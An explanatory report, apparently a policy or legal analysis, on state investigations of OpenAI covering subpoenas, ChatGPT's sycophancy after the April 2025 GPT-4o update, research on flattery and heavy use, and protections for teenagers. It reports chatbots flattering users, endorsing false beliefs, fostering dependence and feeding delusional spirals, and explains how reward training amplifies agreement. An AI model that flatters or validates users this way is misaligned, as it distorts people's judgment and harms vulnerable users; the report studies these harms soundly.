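| 2, 7, 16 | All documents on the intrusion, the unreleased model and tests of advanced hacking | Low per page: a huge volume, much of it technical and secret |

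The most useful requests ask for a specific fact or a written explanation. Request 5, for example, requires OpenAI to commit to one version of events, which the state can then compare with emails from the time. Request 7 is broader. Read literally, it covers every file about a model that the company spent months building.

None of the 16 requests covers what OpenAI told consumers. This is strange for an inquiry into deceptive trade practices, since a deception claim needs a misleading statement or omission as well as a hidden fact. Alabama can collect OpenAI's public statements without a subpoena, but it would need one to get drafts of those statements and internal discussions of what to leave out. New York has reportedly requested information about advertising, which may fill this gap in its own inquiry.

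The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that no request mentions Alabama's residents, and that request 8, on employees who raised concerns, has no time limit. That request could lead the state to the best witnesses, but it could also frighten them, since OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics. Earlier in August, fifteen attorneys general, including Alabama's, had asked the company to ensure that no whistleblower suffered for speaking up, which reduces that risk somewhat. They also warned OpenAI that a court could punish it for losing evidence if the matter led to a lawsuit.

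A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities and publish its findings. We found no information on whether the company met Alabama's deadline, got more time or objected.

### The objections open to OpenAI

Companies most often object that a request is too broad, which usually gets it narrowed rather than cancelled. OpenAI would have to describe the burden specifically, for example by estimating how many million messages a search would return and what it would cost to review them. Of the subjects on the Journal's list, "deep learning models" looks the most open to this objection. The states would lose little by limiting it to the tests and training decisions that affected sycophancy or children's safety.

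Trade secrets are a weaker ground for objecting. No general rule lets a company keep commercially valuable information from an investigator. Courts prefer to impose conditions on disclosure, such as limiting access to named lawyers and experts or requiring them to inspect code on a secure computer. The states also have little use for OpenAI's most valuable secret, its model weights, which are the billions of numerical settings that make a model work. A staff memo about a safety test would be far easier to explain to a jury.

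Legal privilege gives OpenAI much firmer protection. It covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, and a related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Privilege does not cover the facts themselves, so if researchers found that a model encouraged self-harm, the company could not hide that finding by copying a lawyer into the email. It could still withhold the lawyer's opinion of the legal risk.

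Reports by outside experts are harder to classify. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. OpenAI could face the same argument over its review of the July incident, and over any study of distressed users that it would have commissioned even without the threat of lawsuits.

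Users' privacy is a more sympathetic objection, because those users are not under investigation. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can disclose the contents of their users' communications, and a civil subpoena is usually not enough to obtain them. It is unsettled whether the act covers conversations with a chatbot, in which the other party is the company's own software.

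Courts have so far allowed access with conditions. Massachusetts, Washington and 18 others cite several cases, including *Meta Platforms v. District of Columbia*. In 2023, the District's highest court upheld a subpoena in that case for records on accounts that had broken Facebook's rules on vaccine misinformation. It rejected Meta's objections based on the Stored Communications Act and free speech, but the posts were public, unlike chats. The copyright case against OpenAI is a closer precedent. In January 2026, a federal judge in that case upheld an order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The states could study sycophancy in such a sample without learning who the users were, but removing names does not make a conversation fully anonymous because people often describe their jobs, families and towns.

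### The First Amendment and the latest rulings

The law on free speech objections changed in April 2026. Until then, technology companies had done badly when they asked federal courts to block a state's demand before the state tried to enforce it. Google lost such a case against Mississippi's attorney general in 2016, and Twitter lost one against Texas's in 2022. Appeals judges held that both companies had sued too early, because they faced no penalty for refusing until a court ordered them to comply.

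In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed a non-profit to challenge a state subpoena before a judge had ordered it to comply. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious group that counsels pregnant women, for 28 categories of documents, including donors' names, addresses and employers. First Choice sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. Lower courts dismissed the case because there was no such order yet.

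The Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to Sidley, the justices found that the demand for donors' identities, combined with its mandatory language and warnings about contempt, could already discourage people from supporting the group. They also noted that an organisation that first fought in state court and lost might then be unable to raise the same constitutional claim in federal court. The Court did not decide whether New Jersey's subpoena was lawful and sent the case back to the appeals court.

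NetChoice (2025), a trade group for internet companies, filed a brief in support of First Choice. But the ruling rests on freedom of association, and Sidley calls it narrow. OpenAI could use it most easily if New York had demanded records of its lobbying, political allies or work with trade associations, but the Journal's list includes none of these. Techdirt's *With First Choice Women's Centers V. Davenport* (2026) reads the decision as also protecting anonymous speech, which might help OpenAI resist a request for users' names.

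A later case shows which subpoenas are most likely to fail. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 Judge Joseph Goodwin temporarily barred West Virginia's attorney general from enforcing subpoenas against two environmental groups. The state had demanded ten years of files, including drafts, internal arguments and the names of coalition partners. Goodwin stressed that the groups sold nothing relevant to the inquiry and that the attorney general had identified no cheated consumer and had publicly condemned the groups' views. Dickerson's *McCuskey withdraws climate subpoenas, but lawsuit remains* (2026) reports that the attorney general withdrew the subpoenas in November, but the groups have not agreed to end their lawsuit.

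OpenAI's position is almost the opposite. It sells and advertises subscriptions, and the attorneys general have described people they believe chatbots harmed. The First Amendment protects advertising less than political advocacy and does not protect misleading advertising. OpenAI could argue instead that ChatGPT's answers are speech and that the state has no right to examine how the company shapes them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept a similar argument from Character Technologies at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Even if a higher court disagreed with that judge, a demand for test results and old emails would not stop ChatGPT from giving any particular answer.

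### What OpenAI has done so far

OpenAI has publicly promised only to cooperate. No known report describes a motion to quash New York's subpoena, a federal lawsuit challenging it, or a petition by James to enforce it. Such a dispute would usually leave a public court file that journalists would quickly notice, so OpenAI and the states have probably kept any disagreements to private negotiations. The lack of reported filings doesn't show whether OpenAI has been handing over documents every month or has spent half a year arguing about search terms.

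## How to investigate sycophancy and the pursuit of user engagement

In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT even though some of its testers had doubts. The states can use that admission to show that ChatGPT flattered people, but they need a subpoena to find out what OpenAI knew about the harm this could do and whether it accepted the risk to keep people coming back.

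### How training makes a chatbot agree

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. OpenAI then trains it on examples of good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a question, a scoring system rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores depend on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and also on whether users like them, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

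Companies usually predict what people will like with a reward model, which is separate software that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose a user is proud of a seriously flawed business plan, and one answer praises the plan while another points out the flaw. If raters pick the praise a little more often, the reward model scores praise a little higher, and the chatbot learns to praise.

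*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. It treats training as multiplying the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the company trains for high scores, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose a model initially endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 55 to 45. The standard statistical model of such choices turns that preference into a score gap of about 0.2. If every agreeable answer has the same advantage, then with the same rater preference the model agrees 34% of the time when β is 1, 54% when β is 5 and 76% when β is 10. A model that already gives the right answer almost every time changes little, because it rarely produces an agreeable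 answer for training to reward.

People's preference for agreeable answers seems to be weak on average. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three public collections of human ratings in which people chose between two answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Often the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers. In Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries that researchers designed to study people's values, it lost by 2.3 points.

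So the result depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they think they are judging. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons resemble Chatbot Arena more than Community Alignment, since ordinary users press them during their own conversations. This similarity gives the states a good reason to ask for OpenAI's ratings data, which is not public.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

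In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It published a much fuller account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

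OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the release:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally gave good results, but they weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide.
- Expert staff chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style.
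- In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and sycophancy was discouraged in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Managers had to weigh the testers' doubts against the users' approval. They released the update, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

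The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to tell users about subtle updates and their known limitations. These promises may matter more to the states than the apology, because if OpenAI later released a model over similar objections without telling anyone, its public description of its safeguards could have misled people.

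### What staff knew, and how usage figures entered the decision

In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported much of what OpenAI had left out, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) says the company tested several candidates for the April update. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from HH, the version that did best in the A/B test, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

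In its second account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" as one thing A/B tests measure, but it doesn't mention that HH made people return more often. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

The testers' objections were also more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the team raised the problem informally but never put it in a formal test report. The dates and wording of the Slack messages would show how clearly anyone had warned the managers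 who approved the launch.

HH lasted only a few days, but OpenAI replaced it with an earlier version that had a similar fault. Staff called that version GG, and it had been released in late March. CEO Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. A case about HH alone would cover less than a week, but one about GPT-4o could cover months and hundreds of millions of people.

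OpenAI had earlier warnings. In 2020, its researchers examined Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create artificial friends, and some worried about users becoming dependent on it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had, or was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

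OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. This makes it harder to prove that the company knew how many people were in trouble, though it is easier to argue that it should have checked.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it ever had and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and that people returned because they found ChatGPT useful. Many of the employees spoke anonymously, so the states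 would need the messages themselves before relying on any of this in court.

### What experiments show about flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that flattery changes people's judgment. The researchers first compared personal advice from 11 models, including GPT-4o, with advice from humans. The models approved of what the user had done or planned 49% more often. They also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

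They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who were flattered rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

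Because Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the chatbots, the difference in answers must have caused the difference in judgment. But they compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot, so part of the effect may be that criticism made people more apologetic. They also measured people's intentions after one conversation, which may differ from what people did a week later.

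In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People in the chatbot groups discussed a personal matter with it every other day. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

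This effect is small, though it appeared even without memory of earlier chats, which ChatGPT can have. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than people who talked to a neutral chatbot. This suggests the choice of comparison matters a good deal, and OpenAI's experts would certainly point that out.

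### What the evidence shows about heavy use

OpenAI worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the best-known trial of heavy use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

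The trial cannot show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to chat. Someone having a miserable month might use ChatGPT more because of it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, while the people in the worst reported cases used it for hours.

The randomized part of the trial gives more reliable results. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so a chatbot's design affects how long people use it. But among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent on it than those who typed. This result would weaken a state's claim that every engaging feature is harmful.

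Fang and colleagues, four of whom worked at OpenAI, finished the paper on 25 March 2025. A month later, the company released a version of ChatGPT that had made people more likely to return daily. By then, at least some of its staff knew that heavier use was correlated with worse outcomes, even if they didn't know why.

In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Averages across all users could hide serious harm to this group, so the states should ask for separate figures on the heaviest users.

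### The most serious cases

Evidence about delusions is more alarming but weaker on cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) examined 19 chat histories from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. But the researchers chose these histories because something had gone wrong, and chatbots also flatter many people who never become delusional. A fair test would compare them with equally long conversations that ended well, which OpenAI has but outsiders do not.

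Sycophancy could in principle mislead even a perfectly rational person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory recommends. The simulated user could still become confident in a false idea after talking to a flattering chatbot. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a chatbot can mislead by selecting facts that suit the user. The simulation doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

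OpenAI has published estimates of how many people may be affected. In October 2025, it reported the share of weekly users whose conversations contained certain warning signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave its figures for psychosis and emotional attachment, and OpenAI's own post added one for suicide. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, they translate into the following numbers:

| Warning sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
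|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding the numbers together could count some people more than once. The numbers also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any group of 800 million would include many people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, some of whom might have turned to ChatGPT for help.

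Such rare conditions are also difficult to detect. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false cases. The company took its sample after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so the estimates do not describe ChatGPT at its most sycophantic. The states should ask whether OpenAI has applied the same method to conversations from the spring of 2025.

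### Measurements of newer models

Recent models still agree too readily in tests. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in November 2026. When people stated an opinion and then asked a question with two possible answers, the model sided with them 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the subject. A neutral model would do so about half the time. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, only 59.6% of the model's final answers were correct. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised that share to 81.9%.

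Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss political topics with different versions of the model. On average, people rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one. They also trusted the accurate version less. It may have seemed colder as well as more willing to disagree, so the ratings don't prove that people disliked accuracy itself. Versions told to flatter users more did not get better ratings than the ordinary one, and no version led to significantly longer chats.

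This last result weakens the simplest accusation against OpenAI, that more flattery always means more use. But the participants discussed three set topics in at most seven exchanges each, so they had no chance to form a daily habit, which is what the company's return rates measured.

Memory may be making sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user before a message that called for disagreement. On average, the profile raised the share of answers that wrongly agreed with the user by 7 percentage points. The share rose for every model, including GPT-5.2, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

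In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a general increase. The states could ask whether it has found such evidence since. In a test with invented users, models wrongly agreed between 0.2% and 48% of the time even without a user profile, depending on the model, so companies can build models that do well on it. The test doesn't measure how often ChatGPT misleads real users.

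### Which records to demand

Five kinds of record would help the states most:

| Record | Deception | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch reviews | Yes, if they contradict what OpenAI told the public | Yes, if they show that managers knew of a risk to users |
| A/B tests | Only alongside a misleading public claim | Yes, if they show that a version harmed people or that OpenAI ignored signs of harm |
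| Retention targets | No | Not alone, but they could show why OpenAI accepted a known risk |
| Rejected safety proposals | Yes, if OpenAI claimed to have such a safeguard | Yes, if the proposal was cheap and likely to work |
| Complaint logs | Yes, if OpenAI denied a problem that users had reported | Yes, as evidence of harm, though not of how common it was |

Launch reviews should show who approved HH and what that person had read. When OpenAI released it, Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". That boast is a weak basis for a deception claim because it is vague and he criticised the update himself within days. The reviews of later models are more likely to support one, because by then the company had promised to take testers' doubts seriously.

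OpenAI's A/B tests could establish cause better than any outside study. Companies normally assign users to such tests at random, so a difference between the groups would come from the model rather than from the kind of people who used it. In April 2025, OpenAI compared how much people liked each version and how often they returned. It has since developed software to detect signs of psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional attachment. The states could ask it to run that software on the stored conversations from both groups.

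Such a comparison might still be inconclusive. If each group had 100,000 users and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis, there would be about 70 cases in each. Investigators could be reasonably confident that a difference was not due to chance only if one group had over a third more cases than the other. Some users will also have deleted their conversations.

Nearly every consumer company wants its customers to return, so the 5% retention goal in the October 2025 memo is unremarkable by itself. The states should look at what employees suggested doing to reach it. The goal would be irrelevant if they proposed faster answers or a better search function, but it would become part of a strong unfairness case if they proposed making ChatGPT more validating and managers agreed despite warnings about vulnerable users.

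So far, there is little public evidence that OpenAI rejected safety measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe managers overruling an objection to HH, but not turning down a specific safeguard against sycophancy. A rejected proposal would help the states most if it included estimates of how many people it would protect and how much it would reduce usage. OpenAI may have had good reasons to reject some ideas. For example, ending every conversation about suicide would reduce flattery but could leave someone without the help they needed.

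Complaint logs can show when OpenAI learned of a problem. The emails to Altman show that OpenAI had heard of strange conversations by March 2025, a month before HH. Investigators could also use the logs to test Altman's October 2025 statement that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. If complaints about delusions were still arriving at the same rate, the statement could support a deception claim, whereas a fall in complaints would support OpenAI.

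The states should also ask OpenAI to preserve HH, GG and the later versions of GPT-4o in working order. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer test it there. Investigators could test the old versions on OpenAI's own computers and compare their answers with those of newer models.

New York probably can't use its ban on unfair practices in a case about GPT-4o, because OpenAI was scheduled to withdraw the model on 13 February, four days before the ban took effect. Coalition members whose laws already banned unfair practices in 2025 could still bring an unfairness claim.

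### OpenAI's likely defences

OpenAI could reply that people often want an agreeable chatbot, which is true. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Some users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, *Fortune*). Under the unfairness test, a court would have to count this enjoyment as a benefit.

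But people can only choose flattery freely if they recognise it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who think an opinion is impartial can't easily protect themselves from its bias. The defence would be stronger for users who had deliberately picked a friendly personality in ChatGPT's settings, if OpenAI had explained how that personality would behave. It would be weakest for HH, which OpenAI gave to everyone without explaining the change, and which many users disliked.

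OpenAI could also argue that its heaviest users were already unwell. The MIT trial can't rule this out, and participants' loneliness at the start was by far the best predictor of their loneliness at the end. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that flattery affects ordinary people too, but they measured reluctance to apologise, not psychosis. No published experiment shows that sycophancy causes psychosis, and it would be unethical to run one.

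The states may not need that proof for a consumer protection case. A practice can be unfair because it seriously harms a vulnerable minority, and a company that knows such people use its product has more reason to protect them. Some psychiatric experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. The argument about existing illness would help OpenAI more against a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular person's breakdown.

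OpenAI's third defence is that its newer models are different, and there is also good evidence for this. In October 2025, Stanford psychiatrists and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI can fairly say that a case about HH concerns a product it no longer sells.

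If the current models rarely flatter people, the states would have little reason to demand a redesign and could concentrate on penalties for earlier conduct and on independent testing. The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini suggest that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy but not eliminated it. Neither Bhattacharjee and colleagues nor Naveed and Fain measured sycophancy in GPT-6 models, so the states would need OpenAI's own test results or permission to run new tests.

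## How to test ChatGPT's protections for children and teenagers

OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT and requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. For nearly three years after launching ChatGPT in November 2022, it could do little to enforce either rule. A child could give a false date of birth, and parents had no way to control how their children used the product, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* notes.

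OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The states need to find out how often these protections fail, and whether OpenAI's public descriptions of them matched what its staff knew.

### Parental controls

A parent or teenager can invite the other to link their ChatGPT accounts. The parent can then change settings that the teenager cannot, as OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, but most other settings are permissive. Voice conversations, image generation, memory and the use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models stay on unless the parent turns them off. "Quiet hours", which block access at set times, are off until the parent schedules them.

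Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if something seems seriously wrong. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, software must first recognise possible signs of danger. For self-harm and disordered eating, trained reviewers then decide whether the concern is serious enough to alert the parent. The alert briefly describes the problem but includes no transcript. Withholding the conversation protects a teenager who wants to ask about sexuality or abuse at home, but it also leaves a worried parent with very little information.

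The system can fail at every step. Some families will never link their accounts, and a teenager can unlink at any time, although OpenAI then tells the parent. The software can miss a warning sign, and a reviewer can dismiss one or read it too late. Alerts about disordered eating cover only ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, not its separate tools for longer tasks and programming.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, tested the controls within days of their launch. He got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. When he wrote about self-harm from the teenager's account, the alert took about 24 hours to arrive. One journalist's trial can't establish how often alerts are late, but investigators could probably work that out from OpenAI's logs if they record when the software flagged a message, when a reviewer opened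 it and when the alert went out.

### Age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, Panzer reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026). The software is meant to find teenagers who have not given their real age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it bases its predictions on the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. For example, a user who asks about algebra homework every afternoon and is never online during school hours might look like a teenager.

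If the software estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI applies its protections for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. An adult can remove the protections by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie and document within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age.

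An invented example shows how to judge such a system. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 adults:

| Invented example | Treated as a minor | Treated as an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Ten minors get the adult version, and a third of the 135 restricted accounts belong to adults. The software classifies 94.5% of all accounts correctly, but treating everyone as an adult would be correct for 90%. The states should therefore ask for the share of minors missed and the share of adults wrongly restricted, rather than a single accuracy figure.

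If OpenAI restricted more of the accounts whose users' ages it is unsure about, it would miss fewer minors but annoy more adults, some of whom might cancel their subscriptions. Internal memos about when to restrict an account would show how the company weighed children's safety against annoying and losing adult customers.

OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect", but its help page gives no error rate. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the software had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. That is slightly worse than in the invented example, though OpenAI may have improved the software since. The figure doesn't include adults the software wrongly restricted.

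Measuring the error rate of OpenAI's age predictions requires a representative group of users whose ages are known. Persona's checks won't provide one, because most people who take them are adults trying to remove restrictions. A minor whom the software has mistaken for an adult has no reason to take the check. Teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's account would be a better sample, but they have probably been more honest about their age than most. The fairest test would recruit teenagers and adults at random, with parental consent for the minors, and compare their real ages with the predictions.

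Mistakes can also be hard to correct. OpenAI sometimes moves a teenager's account to the adult version in error. It notifies a linked parent, but only the teenager can verify their age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A 15-year-old who prefers the adult version is unlikely to do so. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account after its holder verifies their age, so a teenager who passed the check with an older brother's selfie might keep adult access indefinitely.

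### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, which combines its protections for minors with some new study tools. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that the release covered free and paid personal accounts worldwide, with full availability in Australia due on 8 September.

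The model has stricter rules for these users on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. ChatGPT for Teens also reminds users to take breaks and warns them before they share private images. If a teenager seems to be using it to avoid doing an assignment, it can direct them to Study Mode, which guides them through the problem with questions.

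These protections can fail if OpenAI misjudges a user's age or if the model breaks its rules. OpenAI trains the model to follow the rules, which makes bad answers less likely but not impossible. The company describes the safeguards modestly, as "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content. The headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, gives a stronger impression, but a deception claim would normally have to rest on what OpenAI itself told the public.

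OpenAI has begun publishing tests of how its models answer difficult questions from users under 18. The subjects it lists include self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not emotional dependence. OpenAI's rules also cover emotional dependence, which is harder to test because it develops over weeks. The states should ask whether OpenAI has tested for it and, if so, what the results were.

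### What outside testers have found

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that it had sent an OpenAI model 60 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, 20 times each, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. In October it reported sending 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's.

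These figures do not show what a teenager would see today. The group tested the models through OpenAI's service for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and it chose prompts likely to produce harmful responses. It also ran both tests before OpenAI introduced age prediction. Still, the comparison between models suggests that a newer model isn't automatically safer for teenagers.

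Most of these prompts were single questions, but some of the worst reported cases involved months of conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Consumer Reports found that some experts considered ChatGPT risky for teenagers despite the parental controls.

No independent test of ChatGPT for Teens is publicly known. A good one would simulate conversations that worsen over several weeks and compare teenagers' accounts with adults'. Clinicians would rate the answers without knowing which version produced them. The test would also need to be large. If one risky conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a tester who tries 100 has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. With millions of teenage users, such a rare failure could still harm many of them.

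### How teenagers use chatbots

OpenAI reports that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures are plausible, but they don't show that few teenagers use it heavily or for emotional support.

In another invented example, 95 of 100 teenagers use ChatGPT for 8 minutes a day and the other 5 use it for 140 minutes. The average is 14.6 minutes, and nobody could tell from that figure alone that five teenagers account for almost half of the total time. The states should also ask whether OpenAI included teenagers whom its software had mistaken for adults and whether it could tell when one person used several accounts.

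The figure of nine in ten has a different weakness, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework and also discusses suicidal thoughts with it would count as someone who uses it for learning.

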